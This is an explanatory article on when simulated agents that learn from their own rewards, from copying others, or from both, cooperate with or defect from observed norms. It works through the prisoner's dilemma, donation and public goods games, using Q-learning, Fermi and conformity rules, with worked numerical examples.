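# When do agents trained by social learning follow observed norms and when do they defect?

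## What does it mean for a learning agent to follow a norm or to defect?

Social learning is a change in behaviour that comes from seeing what others do or earn, while reinforcement learning comes from the rewards of one's own actions. People learn in both ways, as do many of the simulated agents that researchers use to study cooperation. The two often lead to the same behaviour, since what most others do tends to be rewarded. They lead to different behaviour in a social dilemma, where each individual earns more by not cooperating, although everyone would earn more if all cooperated.

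An agent on a square grid plays a simple game with each of its four neighbours, three of which cooperate and one of which defects. If the agent cooperates, it earns 1 from each cooperating neighbour and nothing from the fourth, for a total of 3. If it defects, it earns 1.3 from each cooperator, for a total of 3.9. It has tried both actions often enough to have learned that defecting earns more. The agent would cooperate if it only imitated the majority, and defect if it relied only on its own rewards. If it learned in both ways, its choice would depend on how it combined them, and modellers have proposed several quite different combinations.

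### Norms, conformity and defection

A norm is a pattern of behaviour that most members of a group show, approve of, or both. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes descriptive norms, what most people do, from injunctive norms, what most people approve or disapprove of, and shows that the two can conflict. In a hospital parking garage, the researchers either cleaned the floor or littered it with handbills, wrappers and cigarette butts, then tucked a handbill under each windscreen wiper and watched what 139 returning visitors did with it. Most people disapprove of littering, so the injunctive norm was the same in both conditions, but 41% of visitors littered in the dirty garage, compared with 11% in the clean one.

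The gap grew when a passer-by working for the experimenters had just dropped a handbill in view, which drew attention to the state of the floor. In that case, 54% of visitors littered in the dirty garage and 6% in the clean one. The rate in the clean garage was 14% without the passer-by's littering, although the fall to 6% was too small to be statistically reliable by itself. The rate should have risen if visitors were simply imitating the passer-by, or if they littered more on a dirty floor because they thought one more sheet would do little harm there.

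The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which a norm is more than a common pattern of behaviour. People follow a norm conditionally, because they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Brushing one's teeth in the morning is therefore not a norm, however common it is, because people do it whether or not their neighbours do. A norm can also exist with little visible compliance. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the starving Ik hunted alone so that no one could expect them to share the catch.

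Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez (2024), in *Modelling social norms*, match descriptive norms to empirical expectations and injunctive norms to normative expectations. They judge that evolutionary game theory, the field behind most simulations of cooperation, captures descriptive norms well and injunctive norms poorly, with a partial exception for models that include punishment. Most of these simulations are therefore better suited to studying descriptive norms. If four out of five agents in a simulated neighbourhood cooperate, the neighbourhood has a descriptive norm of cooperation, but it has no injunctive norm unless the modeller adds approval or sanctions.

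In *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks*, Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues (2026) define conformity as the tendency to align one's behaviour with what one perceives the majority to be doing. They stress that this tendency is not tied to any particular behaviour. It draws an agent towards cooperation when most of its neighbours cooperate and towards defection when most of them defect.

Defection is the action that gives the individual a higher payoff and the group a lower one. Whether it also breaks a norm depends on what the agent's neighbours do. An agent that defects while three of its four neighbours cooperate is breaking a cooperative norm, but one that defects among four defectors is conforming. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a community with strict norms of honesty into which a large group of thieves moves. The thieves break the norm, while residents who later stop being honest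 because they no longer expect honesty from anyone are adjusting to what they see. A simulation's overall defection rate counts both cases, so a rising rate may mean that agents are abandoning the behaviour around them or that they are following it. Distinguishing the two requires a record of what each agent's neighbours were doing when it chose.

### Three games

People have no incentive to break some norms. In *Norm emergence in spatially constrained interactions*, Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau model the choice of which side of the road to drive on as a game that pays both drivers 4 if they choose the same side and −1 if they do not, so a driver who switches alone loses 5. Philosophers call this kind of norm a convention. With a cooperative norm, expecting nearly everyone else to comply can make defection attractive. Modellers mostly use three games to represent this.

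In the donation game, a cooperator gives up c of its own payoff to give its partner a larger benefit b, while a defector gives nothing. *Interdependence between individual and social learning shapes cooperation with asymmetric exploration* (Hou, She and colleagues, 2025) places the game on a network where each player has k neighbours and treats them all alike.

The donation game is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns the most by defecting against a cooperator, less from mutual cooperation, and less again from mutual defection, which pays at least as much as cooperating with a defector. *The complementary roles of conformity and Q-learning in the prisoner's dilemma* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified "weak" version, in which mutual cooperation pays 1, defecting against a cooperator pays the temptation b, between 1 and 2, and mutual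 defection and cooperating with a defector both pay 0. Here b is the defector's own payoff, whereas in the donation game it is the benefit a cooperator gives to someone else.

In the public goods game, each of N players contributes either 1 or nothing to a common pool. All players, including defectors, then receive an equal share of the pool multiplied by a factor r. Each contribution returns r/N to the player who makes it, so contributing reduces that player's payoff when r is below N but raises the group's total payoff when r is above 1. With five players and r = 3, each player nets 2 if everyone contributes. If one player defects, the defector nets 2.4 and each contributor nets 1.4. In Manfredi and colleagues' network version, an agent with k neighbours plays k + 1 games at once, one centred on itself and one on each neighbour, and takes the same action in all of them.

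In the table, n is the number of cooperating neighbours and m the number of other players who contribute.

| Game | Cooperator earns | Defector earns | Gain from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game, k neighbours | b·n − c·k | b·n | c·k |
| Weak prisoner's dilemma | n | b·n | (b − 1)·n |
| Public goods game, N players | r(m + 1)/N − 1 | r·m/N | 1 − r/N |

The last column matters for claims about when agents break norms, because the gain from defecting depends on the game. In the donation game and the public goods game, it is the same whatever the others do. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, it grows with every cooperating neighbour, so the incentive to defect is largest where the cooperative norm is strongest. An agent surrounded by defectors in that game earns zero whether it cooperates or defects, so it has no incentive to prefer either action.

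### Learning from one's own rewards

Many recent models of reward learning in these games use Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of action values. The entry Q(s, a) is the agent's running estimate of the reward that follows from taking action a in state s, later rounds included. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, give the standard update. When an agent in state s takes action a, receives payoff π and arrives in state s′, it revises the entry as follows:

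Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ π + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much one round changes the entry. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count, and the maximum is the highest value in the table for the next state. The bracketed term is the difference between what the round turned out to be worth and the old entry's estimate.

Fan and colleagues set both α and γ to 0.8 and start every entry at zero. Their full game has a third action, punishment, which this example omits. Suppose b is 1.3, two of an agent's four neighbours cooperate, and the agent defects after defecting in the previous round. It earns 2 × 1.3 = 2.6. The best value for the next state is still zero, so the new entry is 0 + 0.8 × (2.6 + 0.8 × 0 − 0) = 2.08. If the same two neighbours keep cooperating, another defection raises the entry to 2.08 + 0.8 × (2.6 + 0.8 × 2.08 −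 2.08), or about 3.83. Further defections bring it towards 2.6/(1 − 0.8) = 13, the discounted sum of earning 2.6 in every future round.

After that first update, the agent values defection at 2.08 and cooperation at zero, but cooperation is at zero only because the agent has not yet tried it from that state. If the agent had entered the round as a cooperator and cooperated again, it would have earned 2. It would then value cooperation at 1.6 and defection, now the untried action, at zero. An agent that always took the highest-valued action could keep repeating whichever one it happened to try first, so models include some exploration.

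Under the ε-greedy rule the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest value. With two actions and ε = 0.02, the figure in Fan and colleagues' simulations, it takes the lower-valued action in about one round in a hundred. The softmax rule grades the choice by the size of the difference. The probability of defecting is

P(D) = exp(β·Q(D)) / [ exp(β·Q(D)) + exp(β·Q(C)) ]

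where β measures how sharply choice responds to value. With the entries at 2.08 and 0, the agent defects with probability 0.89 if β is 1 and 0.55 if β is 0.1. An ε-greedy agent would defect 99 times in 100 in either case, and would do the same if the entries differed by a hundredth. A slight temptation therefore has a slight effect on a softmax agent and nearly the full effect on an ε-greedy one.

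An agent can respond only to what its state and payoffs tell it. In Fan and colleagues' model, a Q-learning agent's state is its own latest action, and Zheng and colleagues observe that most reinforcement-learning studies of the public goods game define the state the same way. Even in a group with a cooperative norm, such an agent's only information about the norm is the size of its payoffs.

### Learning from others

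Payoff-based copying, one of the two main sorts of copying, means imitating those who earn more. In the payoff part of Manfredi and colleagues' rule, an agent looks at one randomly chosen neighbour and, if that neighbour earned more, adopts its action with a probability that rises with the difference in earnings. This is social learning, but it gives no special support to norms. A lone defector among cooperators earns more than they do, so payoff-based copiers will copy its defection.

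Cultural evolution researchers define conformist copying more narrowly than everyday speech does, as imitating the majority more often than its share alone would imply. *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals* explains that if 70% of a group behave in one way, a conformist learner adopts that behaviour with a probability above 70%. Someone who copied a random member of the group would adopt it exactly 70% of the time and would not count as a conformist. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* shows that random copying of this kind leaves the frequencies of two behaviours in a population unchanged over time, whereas even weak conformity leads the whole population to adopt the one that was more common at the start.

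Payoff-based copying also requires more information. Zheng and colleagues point out that people can often see what others do but not what they earn, and cite experiments in which participants responded more to others' actions than to others' payoffs. They also report one experimental estimate that imitation accounts for about 62% of strategic choices, which leaves a good deal for individual experience to explain. An older use of "social learning" involves no copying. In *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning* (2007), Sen and Airiau used the term for agents that learn from their own payoffs against randomly drawn partners.

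### Equilibria and stationary states

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best reply to the others. In the donation game, and in the public goods game with r below N, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to defect. In the weak prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is an equilibrium, but so is one player cooperating while the other defects, because a player facing a defector earns zero whatever it does. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in any of the three games.

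Bicchieri replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, that an established norm changes the game. People who hold the right expectations come to prefer cooperating when others cooperate, so the dilemma becomes a coordination game with two equilibria, one cooperative and one not. This is plausible for people, but the preferences of a Q-learning agent whose only reward is the game's payoff don't change in this way. For a norm to affect such an agent directly, the modeller must either add a copying rule or let others' sanctions alter its payoffs.

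Simulations report the stationary state, which is the mixture of behaviours around which a population stops drifting. Fan and colleagues run 50,000 steps, average the share of each behaviour over the last 5,000, and average again over ten runs. Manfredi and colleagues can stop a run after 100,000 steps once average cooperation has stayed constant for 30 more steps. An equilibrium depends only on the payoffs, while a stationary state also depends on the learning rule, the network and the amount of exploration. A population can therefore settle at a level of cooperation that is not an equilibrium of its game, for example when conformists repeatedly pass up a better payoff. Individual agents may keep switching behaviour even in a stationary state. An average over 5,000 steps can also be the same for a population that stays near half cooperation and for one that swings between mostly cooperating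 and mostly defecting.

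## What do agents do if they only learn from reward, or only copy?

Two agents that learn only from their own rewards can end up cooperating. In *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), two Q-learners played the same prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each received a reward of 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 1.2 and the cooperator received −0.2. Each agent's state held both players' previous actions, so the agent could learn to respond differently to a partner who had just cooperated and one who had just defected.

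Zheng and colleagues map the results by learning rate α and discount factor γ, for agents that explore in 1% of rounds. Cooperation is high where α is low and γ is high, so that agents revise their estimates slowly and care about later rounds. Some cooperation survives among short-sighted agents (low γ) if α is low. Elsewhere, both agents defect. Near the edges of the high-cooperation region, the two agents earn noticeably different amounts, which in this game can only happen if one exploits the other more often than it is exploited.

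### Why patience and memory matter

In the cooperative region, both agents roughly follow win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that repeats an action after a good payoff (1 or 1.2) and changes it after a poor one (0 or −0.2). If both have been cooperating and one defects, the defector earns 1.2 and its partner loses 0.2. In the next round, the defector repeats its action, the partner switches to defection, and both earn 0. Both then return to cooperation. Compared with continued cooperation, the defector earns 0.2 more in the first round and 1 less in the second.

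An agent that discounts the next round by γ loses by defecting if γ is above 0.2. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, derive the general condition. If T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection, two learners can settle on win-stay, lose-shift when T + P is below 2R and

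γ > (T − R) / (R − P)

Of all sixteen fixed strategies that respond only to the previous round, just two others are equilibria when both players learn, except at special combinations of payoffs. One is Grim, which cooperates only after a round in which both players cooperated. It is an equilibrium only when γ is above (T − R)/(T − P), or about 0.17 with these payoffs. The other is to always defect, which is an equilibrium at any γ. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last action, is not an equilibrium. If one tit-for-tat player defects while the other cooperates, they then take turns exploiting each other, and either would earn more by cooperating.

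Patience makes cooperation possible, but agents sometimes defect by accident while exploring, and this can end it. In Usui and Ueda's equations with a discount factor γ of 0.9, after a round of mutual cooperation, cooperating again is worth 10 and defecting is worth 9.3. Suppose the partner then defects by accident while the agent cooperates. The agent loses 0.2 and lands in a state worth 9, so the round is worth −0.2 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.9. If the learning rate α is 0.1, the agent's estimate for cooperating falls from 10 to 9.79, which is still above 9.3. If α is 0.8, the estimate falls to 8.32, and the agent will defect the next time the pair returns to mutual cooperation. In this example, one accident has this effect whenever α is above a third.

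Ding and colleagues found that when memory is weak or agents are short-sighted, they become more tolerant of a partner's defection. Cooperation then breaks down until both always defect, because tolerance removes the round of mutual defection that deterred cheating.

The agents' initial estimates matter too. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that two Q-learners will move from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift if the learning rate α is small enough and their initial estimates are higher than anything they could earn. Each action then earns less than the agent estimated, which pushes it to try the other one.

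*On the Emergence of Cooperation* (2022) compares Q-learners with participants in laboratory experiments on the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, and reports correlations above 0.8 between their cooperation rates. The changes that make Q-learners cooperate more generally seem to make people cooperate more too, though people may do so through a different process, such as thinking ahead about retaliation.

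### More neighbours, up to a point

A pair of agents is a poor model of a norm because each agent responds to only one other and can retaliate against it directly. Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, put 2,500 Q-learners on a square grid and varied the number of neighbours, k, from 1 to 12. An agent's state was the number of neighbours who had cooperated, so it could learn a separate response to each level of local cooperation. Defecting against a cooperator gave a reward of 1.1. The learning rate, α, was 0.1 and the discount factor, γ, was 0.9. The runs lasted two million rounds.

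On the grid, cooperation peaked at three neighbours. On a scale-free network, where a few hubs have many neighbours and most agents have few, it peaked among agents with four. Even at the grid's peak, agents defected most of the time, with spells of cooperation lasting about 6 rounds and spells of defection about 15.

In Ku and colleagues' model, agents with one neighbour cooperated only when they explored, although a low learning rate (α) and a high discount factor (γ) favour cooperation in Ding and colleagues' pairs. The results probably differ because the two models define the state differently. An agent must know its own last action and its partner's to follow win-stay, lose-shift, and the state in Ku and colleagues' model leaves out the agent's own action.

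With twelve neighbours, an agent's table has 26 entries, many of them for states that rarely occur. These agents switched actions in 14% of rounds, far more than exploration alone would cause, and typically stopped cooperating after one round. Ku and colleagues conclude that agents with too few neighbours miss chances for reciprocity, while agents with too many experience each state too rarely to form a stable policy. Their test of the learning rate fits this explanation. A higher α reduced cooperation in small neighbourhoods but increased it in large ones, where experience is scarce and agents need to learn more from it. Patience had a larger effect, and with γ at 0.7 or below there was almost no cooperation at any neighbourhood size.

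Ku and colleagues treat k as a measure of information, but it also sets how many opponents an agent plays. When an agent has twelve neighbours, each contributes only a twelfth of its average payoff, so one neighbour's retaliation would be a weak deterrent even if every agent had a fully trained table. Varying how many neighbours an agent observes, while keeping the number it plays constant, would show how much of the decline comes from information.

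### Reward learning that looks like norm-following

Ku and colleagues' agents were more inclined to cooperate when a larger share of their neighbours did. Behavioural economists call this conditional cooperation, and we would expect it from someone who follows a descriptive norm. Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016) show in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* that the same pattern can appear in agents that observe nobody.

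Their agents use aspiration learning, a kind of reward learning that needs no table of action values. Each agent has a probability p of cooperating and a fixed aspiration level A. If its average payoff per neighbour, r, is above A, it becomes more likely to repeat what it just did, and if r is below A, less likely. The strength of the adjustment is

s = tanh[β(r − A)]

which lies between −1 and 1, with β setting how sensitive the agent is to its payoff. After a satisfying round of cooperation, p rises by (1 − p)·s. After a satisfying round of defection, p falls by p·s.

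Ezaki and colleagues set the payoffs at 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited. The table shows what happens to an agent with p = 0.5, A = 0.5 and β = 0.4.

| The agent | Cooperating neighbours | Average payoff | New p |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperated | 4 of 4 | 3 | 0.88 |
| cooperated | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0.40 |
| defected | 4 of 4 | 5 | 0.03 |
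| defected | 0 of 4 | 1 | 0.40 |

An agent that has just cooperated is much more likely to do so again if its neighbours cooperated too. It can't observe their actions, but its payoff depends on them. An agent that has just defected does not become more cooperative when its neighbours cooperate, because their cooperation rewarded its defection. Researchers call this combination moody conditional cooperation. In Ezaki and colleagues' simulations, it appeared on a grid, on a random network, in groups with no network and in a public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma on the grid, it required a β that was not too small and an A between 0 and 1, so that mutual defection satisfied an agent but being exploited did not.

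Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, count at least five experiments in which people behaved like moody conditional cooperators. They gave simulated agents this type of strategy and let the agents adjust its parameters by several kinds of payoff-based copying, random copying, best response or reinforcement learning, among other rules. Only reinforcement learning led to stable parameters similar to those of the human players, with about 30% cooperation whatever the network. Because the agents start with the moody strategy, this result explains why the behaviour lasts, while Ezaki and colleagues' model also offers an account of how it arises. The two studies disagree about the aspiration level, A. Cimini and Sánchez's agents match human behaviour when A lies between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation,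 and they consider a lower A questionable. Ezaki and colleagues' model no longer reproduces the human pattern at A = 2, which is in that range.

A correlation between an agent's cooperation and that of its neighbours is weak evidence that the agent is copying them. A better test would change what the agent sees its neighbours do without changing its reward.

### Two rules for copying

An agent that only copies keeps no estimates of what its actions are worth. For payoff-based copying, many models use the Fermi rule. Szolnoki and Chen (2018), in *Competition and partnership between conformity and payoff-based imitations in social dilemmas*, write it as follows, for an agent x that has picked a neighbour y at random:

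P(x adopts y's action) = 1 / (1 + exp[(πₓ − πᵧ)/K])

Here πₓ and πᵧ are the payoffs of agents x and y, and K is the amount of noise. If they earn the same, x copies y with probability one half. If K is small, x nearly always copies a neighbour who earns more and rarely copies one who earns less.

In the weak prisoner's dilemma with b = 1.3, a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour earns 3. If the defecting neighbour also has three cooperating neighbours, it earns 3.9. The cooperator picks that neighbour one time in four. When it does, it adopts defection with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁹), or 0.9999, at K = 0.1, the value Szolnoki and Chen use. Its overall chance of defecting after the update is therefore about 25%. With K = 1, the chance of copying the defector drops to 0.71 and the overall chance to 18%.

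A majority copier ignores payoffs. If N of its k neighbours behave in a certain way, it adopts that behaviour with probability

P(adopt) = 1 / (1 + exp[(k/2 − N)/K])

Szolnoki and Chen print the opposite sign inside the exponential, which would favour the minority and contradicts their description of the rule. With three of four neighbours cooperating and K = 0.1, the agent cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰), or 0.99995. With K = 1, the probability is 0.73, slightly below the 75% of neighbours who cooperate, so at this noise level the rule isn't conformist copying in the strict sense.

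Under the Fermi rule, a form of payoff-based copying, an agent can't adopt an action that none of its neighbours uses, so cooperation never comes back once it has died out. A Q-learner, which learns from reward, can rediscover cooperation by exploring.

### Why conformity protects whatever is already common

Molleman, Pen and Weissing (2013), in *Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour*, examined what happens as conformist copying replaces payoff-based copying. In the simplest version of their argument, conformity works like an extra payoff for each behaviour, equal to a constant s times the share of the population that shows it. Let q be the fraction of learning that is conformist. A population of cooperators then resists defectors if

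q·s > (1 − q)·(T − R)

The left side is the pull of the majority and the right side is the gain from defecting. With s at 0.2, Molleman and colleagues' illustrative value, and a gain of 0.3, q has to be above 0.6. Cooperators can't spread in a population of defectors at any q, because conformity and payoffs both work against a lone cooperator.

Conformity can therefore preserve cooperation but not start it. In the weak prisoner's dilemma with b = 1.3 and q = 0.8, cooperation spreads only if more than about 62% of the population already cooperate. Under pure conformity the threshold would be 50%, because agents would respond only to how common each behaviour is. The remaining payoff-based learning raises the threshold.

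Conformity has different effects in games with other incentives. In a coordination game, such as choosing a side of the road, both conventions are stable without any conformity, and conformity only moves the starting share a convention needs to take over closer to one half. In a snowdrift game, where the better action is the one that fewer others take, payoff-based copying maintains a mixture of cooperators and defectors. Enough conformity eliminates the mixture, and the behaviour that was more common at the start usually takes over.

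In simulations by Molleman and colleagues, cooperation spread between groups less often under conformity than under random copying. Some theorists had argued that conformity would help cooperation spread, because it makes the members of each group alike and so preserves the differences between groups. The simulations had 1,000 individuals in up to 200 groups and started with one cooperator. Individuals occasionally copied members of other groups who had higher payoffs. Cooperation took over more often as conformity replaced payoff-based copying, and more often still when random copying replaced it instead. The benefit therefore came from reducing payoff-based copying. Conformity itself was a handicap because it pushed any cooperator who arrived in a defecting group back towards defection. Molleman and colleagues also point to a simulation with the opposite result, in which whole groups could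 replace one another and cooperation did not have to spread through single newcomers.

Szolnoki and Chen let two copying rules compete. Half of their agents started as payoff-based copiers and half as majority copiers, and each updated its action by its own rule. An agent could also adopt a neighbour's rule, with the Fermi probability. Neither kind of agent keeps action values, unlike the Q-learners that are mixed with copiers in some other models. In many snowdrift games, this competition led to full cooperation where payoff-based copying alone would not. It also helped cooperation in the stag hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation is best for both players but a player who cooperates alone does worse than one who defects.

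Cooperation gained because a block of conformist cooperators earns a lot, so payoff-based copiers next to it tend to adopt its conformity. A block of conformist defectors earns nothing, so it attracts no copiers. This advantage was not enough in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperators of both kinds soon died out when the simulation began from a random start.

### How clusters can favour cooperation

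Szolnoki and Chen's prisoner's dilemma gave cooperators no time to form groups large enough to protect them. Where such groups do form, network structure can let cooperators earn more than the defectors next to them. Manfredi and colleagues simulated the public goods game on a circular lattice, a ring in which each agent's neighbours are the two nearest agents on either side. Suppose that everyone on one side of a border cooperates and everyone on the other side defects. The payoffs near the border follow from the rules of the game:

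| Agent | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator one place back from the border | 2.6 | 6.4 | 10.2 |
| Cooperator at the border | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Defector at the border | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The defector at the cluster's border always earns more than the cooperator beside it. When r is 3 or 4, however, it earns less than the cooperator one place further back, which is also its neighbour. If the defector compares itself with that cooperator, it may switch to cooperation, and the cluster grows. When r is 2, the defector earns more than every cooperator it can see. The simulations without conformity followed the same pattern, as cooperation died out when r was 2 or less, had mixed outcomes at 3, and dominated at 4 and above.

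Conformity by itself favours neither side of this border. Counting itself, the cooperator at the border has three cooperators and two defectors in its neighbourhood, and the defector beside it has the reverse, so each is in its local majority. For this reason, Szolnoki and Chen saw straight borders between conformist cooperators and conformist defectors barely move.

Conformity does make isolated defectors more likely to switch to cooperation. At r = 4, a lone defector among cooperators earns 16, while its neighbours earn less than 13 and cooperators far from it earn 15, so it never copies any of them for their payoffs. Without conformity, Manfredi and colleagues' populations never reached full cooperation. In their model, each agent weighs a neighbour's payoff against how common that neighbour's action is nearby. If conformity has a tenth of the weight, the lone defector has an 8% chance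 of switching in each round, because four of the five agents in its neighbourhood cooperate. An average weight of about 9% was enough to bring populations to full cooperation at r = 4 and above. When the average weight was about 91%, cooperation eventually took over at r = 3 as well.

Conformity made almost no difference to average cooperation when Manfredi and colleagues moved about 5% of the ring's links to random agents, creating a small-world network. Clusters in this network were less compact, and defectors invaded them more easily.

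On a scale-free network, conformity mostly reduced cooperation. Under payoff-based copying, a cooperating hub plays many games and earns far more than its neighbours, so they copy it and it has little reason to copy them. Conformity makes the hub follow the majority of its neighbours instead. Every run with conformity ended in either full cooperation or full defection. When conformity was dominant, average cooperation was about 50% for any return on contributions (r) of 3 or more, so roughly half the runs ended each way. In Ku and colleagues' scale-free network, where agents learned from reward, hubs defected almost all the time and the cooperation came from agents with few neighbours.

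### The same game under different rules

Most of these studies use different games and networks, so we can't tell from comparing them how much the learning rule alone matters. In *MAPPO-LCR*, Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested several rules on the same public goods game. They placed 40,000 agents on a grid in overlapping groups of five, set r = 4.4, and started every run with defectors in the upper half and cooperators in the lower half. At this r, an agent that contributes to all five of its games gets back 0.6 less from its own contributions than it put in.

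| Learning rule | Outcome at r = 4.4 |
|---|---|
| Fermi rule | About 76% cooperate |
| Q-learning | Stable mixture with slightly more defectors than cooperators |
| MAPPO | Everyone defects |

MAPPO, or Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization, is a deep reinforcement-learning method. All agents share one neural network that chooses actions, and during training a second network estimates how good the state of the whole grid is. The network that chooses actions receives the number of cooperators in the agent's group and the share of cooperators on the entire grid. MAPPO agents learn to defect even though they have more information about the descriptive norm than agents using the Fermi rule, who look at one neighbour at a time. Under the Fermi rule, cooperators survive in clusters separated by thin strips of defectors.

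Yang and colleagues' own method, MAPPO-LCR, reached full cooperation at the same r, but with a different reward. It adds 0.75 to an agent's reward for every cooperator in the agent's group, including the agent itself. An agent that contributes gains 0.75 from the bonus and loses 0.6 in the game, so cooperation is the more profitable action, and the result is weak evidence about the effect of the learning rule.

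The ranking of the other three rules by cooperation rate changes with r. MAPPO populations switch from full defection to full cooperation at r = 5, where contributing starts to benefit the individual. Under the Fermi rule, cooperation appears at r = 3.7 and is complete at 5.1. Q-learners cooperate somewhat at low r, but their cooperation rate never passes 60%, even at r = 6, where each agent would earn more by contributing, regardless of what the others did. The temptation to free-ride can't explain their defection at r = 6, and it may not be the only reason they defect at r = 4.4.

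## How can copying and learned values be combined in one agent?

The agent in the opening example has learned that cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 3.9, but three of its four neighbours cooperate. If it chose using only its learned values, by the softmax rule with β = 1, it would cooperate with probability 1/(1 + e^0.9), or 28.9%. If it copied a random neighbour, it would cooperate 75% of the time.

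An agent can combine these tendencies through a mixture of probabilities, value shaping, or imitation as a prior. With suitable settings, each rule makes this agent cooperate about 47% of the time. The rules differ in how they reach that figure and in what the agent does once it can no longer see its neighbours. The agent considers only the current round's payoff, which keeps the arithmetic short.

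### Mixing two sets of probabilities

The mixture rule works out one set of choice probabilities from the agent's values and another from what it sees, and averages them. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, use this form:

P(a) = (1 − σ)·P_own(a) + σ·N(a)^θ / Σ N(a′)^θ

P_own(a) is the softmax probability of action a, and N(a) is the number of others who chose a in the previous round. The copying weight σ is the share of the choice probability that comes from copying. The conformity exponent θ sets how strongly copying favours the majority.

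When σ is 0.4 and θ is 1, the agent cooperates with probability 0.6 × 0.289 + 0.4 × 0.75, which is 47.3%. If θ is 2, three cooperators count for nine and one defector for one, so the copying term rises from 0.75 to 0.9 and the agent cooperates 53.3% of the time.

An agent that follows this rule behaves as if it tossed a weighted coin each round to decide whether to copy or use its own values. It never weighs the two against each other, so raising the reward for defection from 3.9 to 39 would not change the copying term, and the agent would still cooperate 30% of the time.

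*Model 17*, a tutorial simulation of cultural evolution, illustrates how the copying weight affects a group. Each of 200 agents repeatedly chose among four options. One yielded an average reward of 13 and the others 10, and the best option changed every 25 rounds. Without copying, about 40% of agents were choosing the best option by the end of each 25-round period. With σ at 0.3 and θ at 2, 60–70% were. With σ at 0.8, nearly the whole group settled on a single option in each period, usually a wrong one, because too few agents were using their own experience to find the best option.

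### Adding a bonus to stored values

In value shaping, an observed action changes the agent's estimate of what that action is worth. Wu and Toyokawa (2025), in *Tutorial 2*, a teaching text on models of social learning, give a simple version:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + η·f(a)

f(a) is the number of others who chose a, and η is the bonus for each of them. With η at 0.4, the three cooperators raise the value of cooperating by 1.2, to 4.2. The defector raises the value of defecting by 0.4, to 4.3. The gap shrinks from 0.9 to 0.1, and the agent cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e^0.1), or 47.5%.

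The agent adds the bonus to its table of action values, so the bonus carries over to the next round, when the agent adds another. Suppose the agent defects, earns 3.9 and revises its estimate with a learning rate of 0.2. Its value for defecting falls from 4.3 to 4.22. If it then sees the same three cooperators and one defector, its value for defecting rises to 4.62 and its value for cooperating to 5.4, so it cooperates with probability 69%. Under the mixture rule, seeing the same neighbours again would leave the probability at 47.3%.

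In this version, the value of a popular action that the agent doesn't take has no ceiling, because only the agent's own experience can correct it. Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, use a version with a ceiling. When the learner sees someone choose option d, it updates

Q(d) ← Q(d) + αᵢ·[1 − Q(d)]

where αᵢ is an imitation learning rate. In their experiments a win was worth 1 point, so the learner updates as if it had chosen d itself and won. If d starts at 0.2 and αᵢ is 0.25, one observation raises it to 0.4 and a second to 0.55. The steps get smaller as the value approaches 1.

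### Treating copied behaviour as a starting point

An agent can also begin with a copied policy and depart from it only as far as its own values justify. If q(a) is the probability of action a under the copied policy, the rule is

P(a) ∝ q(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ)

where λ sets how costly it is to depart from q. If λ is very large, the agent simply copies. If λ is close to zero, it takes the most valuable of the actions that q allows.

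The formula is the solution to a maximisation problem. Suppose the agent chooses its probabilities P to maximise

Σ P(a)·Q(a) − λ·Σ P(a)·ln[P(a)/q(a)]

The first sum is the agent's expected payoff. The second, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P is from q and is zero when they are identical. With q at 75% cooperation and λ at 0.75, the odds of cooperating are 3 × e^−1.2, or about 0.90 to 1, so the agent cooperates 47.5% of the time. Its expected payoff is 3.47, minus a penalty of 0.13 for departing from its neighbours' behaviour, which leaves 3.34. Pure copying would give 3.23 with no penalty, and constant defection would give 3.9 minus a penalty of 1.04, or 2.86.

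Because q multiplies the rest of the formula, an agent that starts from unanimous cooperation never defects, however large the reward for defecting. Under the mixture rule with σ at 0.4, the same agent could defect up to 60% of the time. A modeller can make defection possible under the multiplicative formula by giving every action a nonzero probability under q. Developers of language models use a penalty of this kind when they train an imitative model further for reward.

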